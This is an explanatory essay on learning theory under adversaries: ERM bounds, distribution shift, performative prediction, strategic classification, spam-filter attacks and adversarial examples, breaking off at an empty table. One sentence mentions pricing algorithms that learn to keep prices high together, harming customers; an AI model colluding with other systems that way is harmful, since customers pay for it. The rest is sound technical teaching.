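# When an adversary chooses the test: how the i.i.d. assumption breaks, why empirical risk minimisation can fail, and training by regret

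## What does the i.i.d. assumption guarantee for empirical risk minimisation?

In machine learning, a computer chooses a prediction rule by trying out candidate rules on past examples. The theory that explains why such a rule should also work on new examples mostly rests on the i.i.d. (independent and identically distributed) assumption that training examples and test cases are independent draws from one fixed probability distribution. This is close enough to the truth for many tasks, such as detecting cats. It can fail when an opponent looks at the model, or at how it has behaved so far, and then decides what the model will meet next, as spammers do when they change their messages to get past a filter. Starting from the usual i.i.d. guarantee, researchers in learning theory, computer security and the training of artificial agents have worked out how much of it still holds against such an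 opponent. Some of them train models to reduce their worst regret instead of their average loss, where regret is the amount by which a model falls short of the best achievable in a given setting.

Suppose a company wants a spam filter and has 10,000 past messages that its staff have marked as spam or legitimate. A model is any rule that labels a message as one or the other. The company considers a fixed list of 1,000 models, perhaps 1,000 settings of the same program, and this list is its model class, F. A loss function assigns a number to each prediction. The simplest assigns 1 to a wrong label and 0 to a right one, but some mistakes can be given larger losses than others. Seldin (2025), in *Machine Learning. The Science of Selection under Uncertainty*, gives the example of a fire alarm, where a missed fire costs a house worth 3,000,000 Danish kroner and a false alarm costs 2,000 for the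 fire brigade. The mathematics below requires only that losses lie between 0 and 1, and losses with an upper limit can be rescaled to fit that range.

The risk of a model f, written R(f), is its expected loss on a fresh message from the distribution D that generates the company's mail. With the 0-or-1 loss, it is the probability of an error. Nobody can compute the risk, because nobody knows D, but the company can compute the empirical risk, or training loss, R̂(f), which is the average loss of f on the 10,000 messages. Empirical risk minimisation (ERM) means choosing the model with the lowest R̂(f). *Environment and Distribution Shift*, a chapter of the online textbook *Dive into Deep Learning*, presents ERM as a practical stand-in for minimising the risk itself.

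A model's training error can be misleadingly low even when the i.i.d. assumption holds exactly. Seldin compares the problem to picking an archer for a competition by asking each candidate for one trial shot. With enough poor archers, one of them will probably hit the bullseye by luck and be picked. For the filter, the archers are models and the trial shots are their labels on the training mail. A useful guarantee therefore has to limit the chance that any model in the class does well on that mail by luck.

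### The guarantee for a finite class

For any small probability δ, the following holds with probability at least 1 − δ over the draw of the n training examples. Every model f in F satisfies

|R̂(f) − R(f)| ≤ ε, where ε = √( (ln|F| + ln(2/δ)) / (2n) ).

Here |F| is the number of models and ln is the natural logarithm. The proof has two parts.

Start with a single model f that the company picked before looking at any data. Let Z₁, …, Zₙ be its losses on the n messages. Each of them lies between 0 and 1 and has mean R(f), and their average is R̂(f). Hoeffding's inequality, which the statistician Wassily Hoeffding proved in 1963, limits how often such an average strays from its mean:

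P( |R̂(f) − R(f)| ≥ ε ) ≤ 2·exp(−2nε²).

The derivation is short enough to give in full.

1. Pick a number λ > 0. The average exceeds its mean by at least ε exactly when exp(λ·Σ(Zᵢ − R(f))) is at least exp(λnε).
2. By Markov's inequality, a non-negative quantity reaches a level t with probability at most its mean divided by t. The probability of the event in step 1 is therefore at most the mean of exp(λ·Σ(Zᵢ − R(f))), divided by exp(λnε).
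3. The exponential of a sum is a product of exponentials. Because the Zᵢ are independent, the mean of this product equals the product of the n separate means. Each of those is at most exp(λ²/8), which is true of any variable confined to an interval of length 1.
4. The probability is thus at most exp(nλ²/8 − λnε). Setting λ = 4ε makes this smallest and gives exp(−2nε²). The same argument covers an average that falls too low, hence the factor 2.

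ERM, however, picks a model after seeing the data, and a model that happens to look better than it is has a good chance of being picked. The company therefore needs all 1,000 gaps to be small at once. By the union bound, the probability that at least one of several bad events occurs is at most the sum of their probabilities, even if the events are dependent. Summing over the class gives 2|F|·exp(−2nε²). Setting that equal to δ and solving for ε gives the formula above.

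With 1,000 filters, 10,000 messages and δ = 0.05, ln|F| is 6.91 and ln(2/δ) is 3.69. Their sum divided by 20,000 is 0.00053, and the square root of that is 0.023. So there is at least a 95% chance of drawing a training sample on which every filter's training error is within 2.3 percentage points of its true error.

What the company cares about is the filter it ends up with. Call the ERM model f̂ and the model with the lowest risk f\*. Then

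R(f̂) ≤ R̂(f̂) + 0.023 ≤ R̂(f\*) + 0.023 ≤ R(f\*) + 0.046.

The outer inequalities use the guarantee, and the middle one holds because f̂ has the lowest training loss by definition. If the best filter on the list mislabels 2% of mail, ERM's choice mislabels at most 6.6%. This bound is relative to the best filter on the list, so if all 1,000 filters are bad, ERM still returns a bad one.

The gap grows slowly with the size of the class, and would be 0.014 for a single model and 0.030 for a million. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a mathematical account of deep learning, describes the logarithm of the class size as the penalty for searching over the class. It also treats the easier case where some model in the class makes no errors under D. ERM's risk can then exceed ε only if a model with risk above ε labels all n messages correctly, which happens with probability at most (1 − ε)ⁿ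 for any one such model. With the company's numbers, this brings ERM's risk below 0.001.

Taking the logarithm of the class size does not keep the bound small when the class grows exponentially with the data. In an example from Seldin, a learner tries to predict from a student's identity number whether the student's birthday falls on an even or an odd day. There are 2n students, the sample has n of them, and the class contains all 2²ⁿ ways of assigning "even" and "odd". Some model in the class fits the sample perfectly, so ERM reaches a training loss of zero. It can only guess for the students outside the sample, so its risk is at least 1/4. The formula's bound on the gap is more than 0.8, which is correct but too loose to be useful.

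### Where the proof uses the assumption

Step 3 of the proof uses independence. Without it, the mean of the product need not equal the product of the means, and the result itself can fail. Seldin asks readers to construct dependent 0-or-1 variables whose average is always at least 1/2 away from its mean. One solution is to toss a fair coin once and copy the result n times. A mail archive comes close to this if most of its spam is from one advertising campaign, and 10,000 messages may then carry only as much information as a few hundred independent ones.

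The argument uses the assumption of identical distribution twice. First, the assumption gives every training loss the same mean, R(f), so the average concentrates around R(f). Hoeffding's inequality does not require identical distributions. If the messages were independent but came from different distributions, the average would still concentrate, but around the mean of their risks. The second use, after training, matters more, because R(f) predicts the filter's future errors only if tomorrow's mail also comes from D. We cannot verify that condition from the proof or the training data, since the data include none of tomorrow's mail.

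The union bound uses the term ln|F| to account for ERM choosing a model after seeing the data, but the formula has no term for an adversary who chooses the test data after seeing the model.

### Infinite classes and the VC dimension

Most practical classes are infinite. For example, a filter that adds up weighted word counts has a continuum of possible weights. The term ln|F| is then infinite, so the bound guarantees nothing. We can repair the bound by counting the different labellings that the class can produce on the n messages, instead of counting models. There are only finitely many such labellings, and two models that give the same labels to all n messages have the same training loss.

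The Vapnik–Chervonenkis (VC) dimension measures this richness as the largest number of points that the class can label in every possible way. One example is the class of filters that flag any message with more than k links, where k is a threshold. For any single message with at least one link, some k flags it and another passes it. But if one message has two links and another has five, no k flags the first and passes the second. This class therefore has VC dimension 1, although it contains infinitely many filters. Filters that draw a flat boundary through a space of d numerical features have VC dimension d + 1.

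A class of VC dimension v can produce at most nᵛ + 1 labellings of n points, far fewer than the 2ⁿ possible ones when n is large. Seldin derives from this that, with probability at least 1 − δ, no model's risk exceeds its training loss by more than √( 8·ln(2((2n)ᵛ + 1)/δ) / n ). The constants are loose. For a flat boundary over ten features, the formula gives a gap of 0.30 with 10,000 messages, which is too large to be reassuring, and 0.036 with a million.

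For the theory the exact figure matters less than the dividing line. As Rakhlin, Sridharan and Tewari (2018), in *Online Learning*, recall, for i.i.d. data the learner's shortfall against the best model in the class can go to zero under every distribution if and only if the VC dimension is finite, and ERM is then an algorithm that achieves it. (When an adversary picks the cases one at a time, a stricter measure, the Littlestone dimension, takes over this role.)

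### Whole environments as the draws

The same argument works when each draw is an environment, meaning a setting with its own distribution of cases, rather than a single message. Suppose a vendor wants to sell one filter to many companies, and each company's mail is an environment. The vendor draws m companies independently from a distribution Q over companies, samples mail from each, and records each model's average loss at each company. For a given model, these m averages are independent and lie between 0 and 1, and the expected value of each is the model's risk averaged over Q. Hoeffding's inequality and the union bound then apply as before, with m in place of n.

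The guarantee is much weaker when the formula counts companies instead of messages. With 1,000 models and 100 companies, the worst-case gap is 0.23, and collecting 10,000 messages from each company does not reduce it. The vendor would need 10,000 companies to get back to 0.023. If companies' mail is much alike, the real gap will be smaller.

The guarantee covers the expected loss at a new company drawn from Q, which is an average over companies. A filter with an average risk of 0.01 might err on 1% of mail everywhere, or it might be perfect at 99 companies in 100 and wrong about every message at the remaining one. Markov's inequality limits how common bad environments can be: with an average risk of 0.01, at most 2% of companies can see an error rate of 50% or more. It doesn't limit how high the error rate can be at those companies. The training set may not reveal the problem, because 100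 random draws from Q have about a 37% chance of missing a type of company with frequency 1%. A type with probability zero under Q never appears in training, and the guarantee doesn't bound the loss there.

When environments are drawn at random from Q, rare disasters get little weight in the average loss. An adversary who can choose the environment has no reason to pick each one as often as Q would. The same is true of individual messages within an environment. If a spam filter gets 1% of messages wrong, a spammer could send only messages of that kind.

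### Regret in an environment and cumulative regret

A high loss can mean that the model is poor or that the environment is hard. Regret separates the two. The regret of a model f in an environment e is its risk there minus the lowest risk that any model in the class achieves there:

Regretₑ(f) = Rₑ(f) − min over g in F of Rₑ(g).

Suppose the staff at one company disagree about which newsletters are spam, so even the best filter on the list errs on 28% of messages. Filter A errs on 30%, so its regret is 0.02. At a second company, the best filter errs on 1% and filter A errs on 10%, so its regret is 0.09. The first company is filter A's worst environment by risk, but the second is its worst by regret. Regret also depends on the class F, because adding a model with lower risk than the current best raises the regret of all the others even though their errors stay the same.

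Textbooks often call this regret "excess risk". Rakhlin and colleagues use it to define the problem of learning from i.i.d. data as finding the procedure whose expected regret is lowest under the worst distribution. In the example, the finite-class guarantee bounds ERM's regret at 0.046 in one environment, D, but gives no bound for any other.

"Regret" also has a second meaning in the literature. In online learning, a learner predicts, sees the result, adjusts, and predicts again, for T rounds. Its cumulative regret is its total loss over those rounds minus the total loss of the best single model in hindsight. If a filter that updates after every message makes 120 errors on 1,000 messages, and the best fixed filter would have made 100 on the same messages, the cumulative regret is 20. This definition doesn't assume a distribution, so it also applies when an adversary chooses the sequence.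 But it compares the learner with one fixed model, so a learner can have low cumulative regret and still make many errors if no fixed model does well.

An example of Seldin's, adapted to filters, shows how much the two kinds of regret can differ. Suppose 1,000 filters each guess every label by an independent coin toss. All of them have risk 1/2, so each has zero regret in this environment. Over 1,000 messages, any learner that follows them makes 500 errors on average. The luckiest filter in hindsight makes about 59 fewer on average, by Seldin's approximation √(½·T·ln|F|). This difference is the expected cumulative regret, and no learner could have avoided it.

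### Shift without an adversary, and with one

The guarantee holds for every distribution D, including one that an adversary chose to be as difficult as possible. Even if a spammer knows the training method, ERM's filter stays within 0.046 of the best filter on the list, as long as the spammer chooses D before training and both the training mail and the later mail come from it. The guarantee no longer applies if the distribution changes between training and use.

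Most such changes happen independently of the model. Dive into Deep Learning sorts them into three kinds. In covariate shift, the inputs change but the rule that connects them to labels does not, as when a classifier is trained on photographs of cats and dogs and tested on cartoons. In label shift, the proportions of the labels change, as when a disease becomes more common. In concept shift, the meanings of the labels change, as with the names for soft drinks, which differ between regions of the United States. Seldin's example is a language model that is trained on The Wall Street Journal and then applied to Twitter. Even these changes are harmful, and learning is impossible without some assumption that links the old distribution to the new one. If the labels "cat" and "dog" swapped meanings overnight, the pictures would look exactly as before, so a classifier could not detect the change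 from them.

Still, in these cases the distribution would have changed in the same way whichever model the designer had deployed. The designer can therefore sample the new inputs, give more weight to the training examples that resemble them, and retrain without causing another shift. This method fails for inputs that had no chance of appearing in the training data. When an adversary chooses the inputs, the distribution depends on the model, so deploying a retrained model changes the distribution again.

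Dive into Deep Learning lists both spammers who invent new kinds of message and a shop's recommendation system that keeps suggesting Santa hats after Christmas. The two might look alike in a log of errors, but Seldin seems right to put spam filtering in a separate category, adversarial environments, because spammers react to the filter, whereas Christmas ends regardless of what the shop recommends. People may also adapt to a deployed model purely for their own benefit, without wanting it to fail.

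Adversaries differ in what they see before they act. An oblivious adversary fixes all its choices in advance. A spammer who writes the whole year's messages in January and sends them on schedule is oblivious. An adaptive adversary chooses after seeing the model or its past behaviour, like a spammer who tries out each draft on the filter and sends only what gets through. In the version of the game that Rakhlin and colleagues analyse, the learner first commits to a probability distribution over models. The adaptive adversary picks the next case knowing that distribution, and the learner then draws the model it will use in that round.

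In the theory, an oblivious adversary knows the learner's algorithm and writes the worst sequence for it, but cannot foresee the outcome of the learner's random choices. If the learner makes no random choices, the adversary can calculate every prediction beforehand, so an oblivious adversary can do as much damage as an adaptive one. For a filter that a company trains once and then ships, the main source of randomness is the training sample. A spammer who has to commit before seeing the filter does not know which of the 1,000 models the company will select.

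## How can an adversary change the distribution a model is tested on?

Adversaries differ in how much of the test distribution they can change, as well as in what they see before they act.

The most limited kind of adversary can only reweight the distribution, changing how often existing cases occur without creating new ones. For example, a spammer reweights by repeatedly resending old messages that got through the filter. A case z with probability D(z) under the original distribution D gets the new probability w(z)·D(z), where the weights w(z) are never negative and average 1 under D. Cases with probability zero stay at zero, so a large enough sample from D would include every case this adversary can use to cause a mistake.

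An adversary who can alter cases turns a message x into x′, usually within some limit, such as 20 extra words. D might never have produced the altered message. Its correct label stays the same, because spam with 20 polite words added is still spam.

An adversary who can build new environments can choose both the inputs and the rule for what counts as correct. For example, someone who designs mazes for a robot can combine walls, exits and starting points in ways that no training maze did, so a habit that led the robot to the exit in training may now lead it to a dead end.

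An adaptive adversary has the greatest power, which is to respond to the deployed model. This power depends more on when the adversary acts than on what tools it has. It makes the other powers more dangerous, because the adversary can aim them at that particular model's weaknesses.

### Risk when the distribution depends on the model

Write D(f) for the distribution of cases that model f meets once it is in use. Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, call the expected loss under this distribution the performative risk:

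PR(f) = E[ℓ(f, z)], with z drawn from D(f),

where ℓ(f, z) is the loss of f on case z. The i.i.d. assumption is the special case in which D(f) = D for every f. As Kirev, Baltadzhiev and Konstantinov (2025) point out in *PAC Learnability in the Presence of Performativity*, D(f) covers both attackers who want the model to fail and people who adapt for their own benefit.

Designers usually check a model on a held-out test set, which is data kept out of training. If the company holds out 2,000 messages, then by Hoeffding's inequality for a single model, there is a 95% chance that the filter's error rate on them is within about 3 percentage points of its risk under D. But the risk in use is the risk under D plus the change caused by spammers' response to the filter. The held-out messages carry no information about that change, so holding out more of them would not help. Suppose two companies have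 identical archives and filters, but nobody reacts to the filter at the first company, while spammers find its weakest spot within a day at the second. Both held-out tests give the same error rate, which is a good estimate of the risk in use only at the first company.

The company also cannot sample from D(f) in advance, because that distribution exists only once f is in use. It can then measure how well f performs, but another model g would have been tested on D(g) instead.

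Kirev and colleagues prove that learning from the old data alone is impossible if the response can be arbitrary, but the old data can be enough if the designer knows the form of the response. One of their examples is a navigation app that labels roads "busy" or "clear". Suppose a road has a 60% chance of heavy traffic when the app gives no advice. The label "busy" sends drivers elsewhere and lowers the chance to 30%, while "clear" attracts drivers and raises it to 64%. On the old data, "busy" is the better label because it is wrong 40% of the time and "clear" is wrong 60% of the time. In use, "busy" is wrong 70% of the time and "clear" 64%, so "clear" is better. When the chance responds linearly in this way and the designer knows the constants, they can correct each old example's loss for the response. The average of the corrected losses is an unbiased estimate of the performative risk, and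 minimising it works for every class with finite VC dimension.

Data that a designer collects after deployment can also mislead. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026), a synthesis of this literature, describes a model that predicts which patients will return to hospital. If staff act on its warnings and the patients stay well, a model retrained on those outcomes will underestimate the risk for later patients who get no such help. *Performative Learning Theory* (Rodemann, Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues, 2026) analyses the worst case, in which the people in the sample behave as the model predicted while the wider population does the opposite.

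### Spammers and applicants

Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues described this problem early, in *Adversarial Classification* (2004). They noted that existing methods for drifting data let the distribution change over time but did not let the change depend on the classifier. They modelled spam filtering as a game between a filter and a spammer. The filter used naive Bayes, then the standard method, which scores each word by how much more common it is in spam than in legitimate mail, adds up the scores, and flags a message if the total exceeds a threshold. The simulated spammer knew all the scores. In the simplest version, the spammer added the words with the lowest scores until the total fell below the threshold, and gave up if that took more than 20 words.

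On a collection of 2,412 legitimate and 481 spam messages, the filter missed 94 spam messages before the spammer changed anything and all 481 afterwards. Dalvi and colleagues then built a filter that accounts for the spammer's changes. For each incoming message, it works out which spam messages the spammer would have turned into this one, and includes their probabilities when deciding whether the message is spam. This filter missed 93 spam messages and blocked no legitimate ones.

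That recovery depends on the generous assumptions that each side knows the other's costs and that the spammer does not suspect the filter has changed. When both sides kept adapting, performance swung between two levels indefinitely. Words that the spammer added stopped looking innocent, so the spammer dropped them, and they became useful again. Lowd and Meek objected in *Adversarial Learning* that no real attacker has perfect knowledge of the filter. But an attacker may still be able to learn enough about it, because they also found efficient ways to reverse engineer linear classifiers and demonstrated them on spam data.

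*Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2015) considers people who want a favourable decision, rather than attackers. Its opening example is the finding that pupils do better at school when their parents own more books. If a school used this to select pupils, parents would soon buy books they had no intention of reading. In the paper's model, a player called Jury publishes a classifier, and another called Contestant, who knows the classifier, can then change the input at a cost. Being accepted instead of rejected is worth 2 units to Contestant, so if the original input would be rejected, Contestant will change it whenever acceptance can be secured for less than 2. Jury wants decisions that are correct for the original input.

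A small example shows how this defeats ERM. People's true scores are uniform on [0, 1], and those at 0.5 or above are qualified. Anyone can raise their displayed score by up to 0.2 without gaining any real ability. The designer must choose a threshold using data from before anyone had a reason to cheat.

| Threshold | Errors on old data | Errors after gaming |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0% | 20% |
| 0.6 | 10% | 10% |
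| 0.7 | 20% | 0% |

ERM picks a threshold of 0.5, which makes no errors on the old data. Once the threshold is public, everyone with a true score between 0.3 and 0.5 can reach it, so the designer wrongly accepts 20% of the population. A threshold of 0.7 does worse on the old data because it wrongly rejects everyone between 0.5 and 0.7. After gaming, those people can raise their displayed scores to 0.7 and be accepted, while nobody with a true score below 0.5 can reach it. More old data would only make the designer more confident in 0.5.

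The designer can still find the threshold of 0.7 without deploying anything, by working out how each person in the old data would respond to each threshold and counting the errors that remain. *Strategic Classification with Randomised Classifiers* (2025) calls this strategic empirical risk minimisation. Hardt and colleagues prove that a version of it runs efficiently and comes close to the best possible accuracy when the cost of a change is the cost of the new state minus the value of the old one, or zero if that difference is negative. In that case, the designer needs to consider only thresholds on the cost of a state. For arbitrary costs, even getting close to the best classifier is NP-hard, so no efficient algorithm exists unless P = NP.

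Hardt and colleagues also tried their method on 7,076 reviews from Apontador, a Brazilian social network, half of them spam. They assumed that a spammer can freely change the length of a review but loses income by removing a web link. Their classifier beat a standard one even when there was only a little gaming, and even when they deliberately gave it the wrong costs for these changes. The gaming was simulated, so the experiment did not test whether real spammers respond this way.

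The error rate does not reflect the burden on the fifth of the population who are qualified but have to game to pass the 0.7 threshold. An honest person with a score of 0.6 who refuses to game is turned away. *The Role of Randomness and Noise in Strategic Classification* (2020) makes this complaint about a similar example, in which the designer raises a pass mark from 50 to 52.

### Who moves first

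In these games the designer commits to a model and the other side then responds. Economists call this a Stackelberg game. Going first can be costly. Suppose a filter can block only one of two kinds of spam, A or B, and the spammer sends only one kind. If the company has to choose first, the spammer sends the other kind and the filter misses everything. If the spammer has to choose first, the company blocks that kind and misses nothing. In general,

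min over f of max over D of R_D(f) ≥ max over D of min over f of R_D(f),

where R_D(f) is the risk of f under D. The left side is the designer's loss when the adversary moves second, and the right side is the loss when the designer moves second. In the spam example they are 1 and 0. A company that picks at random, and hides the result until the spammer has committed, brings its expected loss down to 1/2.

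In the applicant example, going first doesn't harm the designer, because one threshold works well even against the applicants' best response to it. The designer who chose 0.5 made the mistake of ignoring that the applicants would respond.

Some designers keep the model secret to try to stop people from adapting to it. Hardt and colleagues think this is fragile, since details leak and outsiders can infer much about the model from its decisions. *Strategic Classification in the Dark* (2021) studies people who have to guess at the model and may adapt to a wrong guess. The test distribution then depends on what people believe about f as well as on f.

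### What happens when the designer keeps retraining

The usual remedy for gaming is to collect fresh data and retrain. In the threshold example, the result depends on how people use the 0.2 they can add to their scores. If everyone always adds the full amount, one round of retraining sets the threshold to 0.7. Suppose instead that people raise their scores only when it gets them in, and only as far as the threshold. Suppose also that scores come in steps of 0.01, and that the designer keeps the current threshold unless another does better on the latest data. After the first deployment, a crowd of unqualified people displays exactly 0.50, so retraining moves the threshold to 0.51. People then raise their scores to 0.51, and the cycle repeats until the threshold reaches 0.60. At that point about half of the crowd at the threshold is qualified, and rejecting the crowd would cause more errors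 than accepting it. Retraining therefore stops at 0.60 with 10% errors, although a threshold of 0.70 would produce none.

Perdomo and colleagues call a model performatively stable if it has the lowest risk on the distribution it brings about, so that retraining returns the same model. A model is performatively optimal if it has the lowest performative risk. The threshold of 0.60 is stable but not optimal. Stackelberg solutions of strategic classification are performatively optimal, but the framework also covers cases without gaming. For instance, a bank that predicts a default may charge a higher interest rate and so make the default more likely.

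They also worked out when retraining settles down. Let a model be a list of numbers θ. Three constants matter.

- ε measures how strongly the world responds. If θ moves by a distance d, the distribution moves by at most ε·d, measured by the average distance that probability has to travel to turn one distribution into the other.
- β limits how fast the slope of the loss changes when the data or θ change.
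- γ is the least curvature of the loss in θ. A loss with high γ has a sharply defined minimum.

Suppose two starting models differ by d. The distributions they produce differ by at most εd, which changes the slope of the average loss by at most βεd. A minimum with curvature γ then moves by at most βεd/γ. Each round of retraining therefore multiplies the difference between the models by at most εβ/γ. If ε < γ/β, this factor is below 1, and retraining converges to a single stable model from any starting point.

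The simplest illustration is a model that predicts one number θ, with squared loss, when the outcome has mean a + bθ and a fixed spread. The best prediction for data from the last round is the mean of those data, so retraining sets

θₜ₊₁ = a + bθₜ.

The stable point is θ\* = a/(1 − b), and each round multiplies the gap between θ and θ\* by b. Here β = γ and ε = |b|, so the condition becomes |b| < 1. Take a = 1 and start from θ = 0. With b = 0.5, the predictions are 1, 1.5, 1.75, 1.875 and so on, approaching 2. With b = −1.2, they are 1, −0.2, 1.24, −0.49, 1.59, and the swings keep growing. A stable point still exists at about 0.45, and a designer who deployed it would predict the mean perfectly, but retraining reaches it only by starting there. Moving only halfway to the new answer each time would fix this case, because the factor becomes −0.1. It would not help with b = 1.2, where the factor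 is still 1.1.

In a simulation based on 18,357 credit records, Perdomo and colleagues let applicants adjust three of ten features, such as the number of open credit lines, in response to the current model. Full retraining converged within a few rounds when the response was weak but failed to converge when it was strong. A variant that takes one small step per round also converged for weak responses, although none of the response strengths tested met the theoretical condition for its convergence. These conditions guarantee convergence for a whole family of problems, so a particular system may still converge when the response is stronger than they allow.

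In the example with mean a + bθ, the stable model is also optimal. The two can differ when predictions affect how predictable the outcome is. Perdomo and colleagues show this with a biased coin. In one version using their formulas, the coin comes up heads with probability 0.7 + 0.2θ, and the model predicts 0.5 + θ. (For a second, mirror-image coin, the model predicts 0.5 − θ.) The stable model has θ = 0.25 and predicts 0.75, which is the true chance of heads. The optimal model has θ = 1/3 and predicts 0.83 when the true chance is 0.77. Its squared loss is still lower, at 0.183 against 0.188 for the stable model, because the higher θ makes the coin less random.

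The difference is tiny here, and Perdomo and colleagues prove that it stays small when the response is weak and the loss is well behaved. But in general, stable models can be far from optimal. Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic (2021) stress this in *Outside the Echo Chamber* and look for ways to minimise the performative risk directly.

All of this assumes that the same model always produces the same distribution. That is reasonable for applicants with fixed costs, but less so for spammers, who learn new tricks even when the filter doesn't change. Designers facing such opponents need the theory of games in which the adversary responds after every prediction.

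### Does every deployed AI system face this gap?

*Solipsistic Superintelligence is Unlikely to be Cooperative* (Trivedi, Jaques and colleagues, 2026) argues that the problem extends beyond classifiers. Developers train AI systems on fixed text, fixed reward models and fixed benchmarks, as if the world would not react. After deployment, people change their habits, institutions change their rules, and other AI systems are retrained. The paper defines a "train-test-deploy gap" as a system's performance on historical data minus its performance once others have responded to it. This extends the difference between D and D(f) to systems that act over many steps among several parties.

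The paper also claims that optimising against historical data is "self-undermining", meaning that changes which improve performance in training make it worse in deployment. In the threshold example, this happens between 0.5 and 0.7, where each step down removes errors on the old data but adds as many after gaming. It doesn't happen below 0.5, where raising the threshold reduces errors both on the old data and after gaming.

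Trivedi and colleagues give sufficient conditions for a training improvement to make deployed performance worse. The improvement's total effect is the direct gain, with everyone else's behaviour fixed, plus the effect of everyone else's response. They assume that other people's adaptation is strong and harms the deployer, and conclude that the harm outweighs the gain. The proof sketch also requires the responses to go in the harmful direction, which their size alone does not ensure. With that assumption added, the result is correct, but most of the conclusion is already in the assumptions. Whether other people's adaptation hurts the deployer is an empirical question, and the answer will vary between systems.

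Among the paper's examples, search engines fit the pattern well, since each change in ranking prompts new tricks by website owners. Pricing algorithms do not fit it, because when several of them learn to keep prices high, their adaptation to one another benefits the firms that deployed them and harms customers. That is a serious problem, but those firms are not undermining themselves. The finding that habitual users of satellite navigation form weaker mental maps is evidence that people adapt, but not that navigation systems now perform worse. Trivedi and colleagues also expect the gap to grow as systems become more capable, but neither the proposition nor these examples establish that.

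One could object that a capable enough system could predict the reactions and allow for them. Trivedi and colleagues reply that large deployments create situations with no precedent, that forecasts change what they forecast, and that there are too many parties to model. Perdomo (2025), in *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*, weakens the second point by proving that a learner can always find forecasts that match the outcomes they influence, however people react, provided the reactions follow a fixed rule and the learner observes outcomes under its own forecasts. Because of these conditions, the proof doesn't resolve the worry about unprecedented situations.

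A forecast can also be useless even if it matches the odds it brings about. Suppose an event always happens if the forecast is above 50%, never happens if it is below 50%, and is a coin toss at exactly 50%. A forecast of 50% then gets the odds exactly right but has the highest squared loss of any forecast, while a forecast of 100% is always right. Perdomo proves more generally that a forecast can pass every such test of accuracy and still have the worst performative risk.

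Trivedi and colleagues propose testing systems against counterparts that adapt to them, so that the test distribution depends on the system, as D(f) does. This addresses the basic weakness of a held-out set, but the designer has to specify how the counterparts adapt. In the threshold example, a simulation in which people can add only 0.1 would lead the designer to set the threshold at 0.6, and a tenth of the real population would then be wrongly accepted.

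## How much can a trained model lose when an adversary picks the test?

How much a model can lose depends on what the adversary can change. The easiest case to analyse is an adversary who can only reweight the distribution, because then a single number, B, limits how far the error rate can rise. The adversary can raise the probability of any event by at most a factor of B, so no weight w(z) exceeds B.

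### The factor-B bound

Suppose a filter has error rate ε under the original distribution D. Let M be the set of messages that it mislabels, so M has probability ε under D. The adversary's distribution D′ gives M a probability of at most Bε, and no probability exceeds 1. The error rate under D′ is therefore at most

min(1, Bε).

An adversary who knows M can reach this limit. If Bε is below 1, the adversary gives weight B to every message in M and weight (1 − Bε)/(1 − ε) to the others. The average weight is then Bε + (1 − Bε) = 1, as required, and M has probability Bε. If Bε is 1 or more, the adversary gives weight 1/ε to every message in M and zero to the others, so the filter gets every message wrong.

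If a filter has a 1% error rate, an adversary can raise it to up to 20% when B = 20 and to 100% when B = 100. The finite-class guarantee bounded the error rate of ERM's filter at 6.6%, and from that rate an adversary can reach 100% with B = 16.

When losses can take values between 0 and 1, the same reasoning limits the risk to B times the original risk, but the adversary cannot always reach that limit. The best attack puts all the probability on the 1/B of cases with the highest losses, so the new risk is the average loss over those cases. For example, a filter with a loss of 1 on 1% of messages and 0 on the rest has a risk of 0.01, and so does a filter with a loss of 0.01 on every message. With B = 20, the adversary can raise the first filter's risk to 0.20 but cannot raise the second's.

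A low regret under D doesn't protect the designer either. Suppose two filters each misclassify 1% of messages, with no overlap. The company's regret under D is zero whichever filter it deploys. An adversary with B = 100 can then send only messages that the deployed filter gets wrong and the other gets right, which raises the regret to 1.

A designer who knows B can use the bound to calculate how accurate the filter must be on ordinary mail. To keep the error rate under 10% against an adversary with B = 100, the filter needs an error rate under 0.1% on ordinary mail. Classifying about 3,000 held-out messages without a mistake would be good evidence of that, since a filter with an error rate of 0.1% or more has at most a 5% chance of doing so.

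Often the designer has no good way to choose B. A spammer who can resend one message a million times can raise its probability by an enormous factor. In that situation it may be more natural to limit the adversary's share of the traffic. If 5% of a company's mail comes from a spammer who sends only messages that the filter gets wrong, a filter with 1% error on the rest has an overall error rate of about 6%. That may be acceptable to the company, even though all of the spammer's messages get through. (Learning theorists call an adversary with a fixed B smooth, and such a limit makes some guarantees possible again.)

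### An environment too rare to appear in training

The bound also applies when the adversary chooses whole environments. Suppose a designer trains a model on 1,000 environments drawn independently from a distribution Q, and one type of environment has probability 1/10,000 under Q. The chance that it never appears in training is

(1 − 1/10,000)¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.905.

The training loss is then the same whether the model works in that environment or fails completely. Failing there adds 0.0001 to the average loss over Q, too little to notice in almost any test. An adversary who can select the environment raises its probability from 1/10,000 to 1, so B is 10,000 and the failing model's loss is 1.

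The designer would need about 30,000 environments for a 95% chance of seeing this type at least once. Even then, one example may not change which model ERM selects. Suppose model A has a loss of 0.012 in ordinary environments and zero in the rare one, while model B has a loss of 0.010 in ordinary environments and 1 in the rare one. If one of 1,000 training environments is the rare one, the average training loss is 0.0120 for A and 0.0110 for B. ERM selects B, although an adversary can raise B's loss to 1 and A's to only 0.012.

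When there are many kinds of rare environment, the designer is almost certain to miss some. If there are 100 such types, each with probability 1/10,000, a sample of 1,000 environments misses about 90 of them on average. A model that fails in all 90 loses only 0.009 on average over Q, but the adversary needs to find just one of them to make it fail.

### Image classifiers and adversarial examples

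The factor B does not limit an adversary who can alter cases, because an altered case may have had probability zero under D. Such an adversary can also cause errors on cases that the model would have got right. To measure this, let U(x) be the set of inputs that the adversary can turn x into. The robust risk of a model f is

R_U(f) = E[ max over x′ in U(x) of ℓ(f, (x′, y)) ],

where the average is over inputs x and labels y drawn from D. With the 0-or-1 loss, f gets credit for an input only if it labels every permitted alteration of that input correctly.

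Researchers have measured this most thoroughly for image classifiers. An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered, often too slightly for a person to notice, so that a model gets it wrong. In the usual test on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten categories, the attacker may change each colour value by up to 8 on a scale of 0 to 255. RobustBench, a public leaderboard, runs AutoAttack, a standard set of four attacks, on each network and reports the share of images that the network still labels correctly.

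The main defence is adversarial training. For each batch of training images, the program searches for the permitted alterations that most increase the current network's loss, usually by taking several small steps in the direction that increases it. It then updates the network to label the altered images correctly.

| Network | Images | Largest change per colour value | Accuracy on ordinary images | Accuracy on altered images |
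|---|---|---|---|---|
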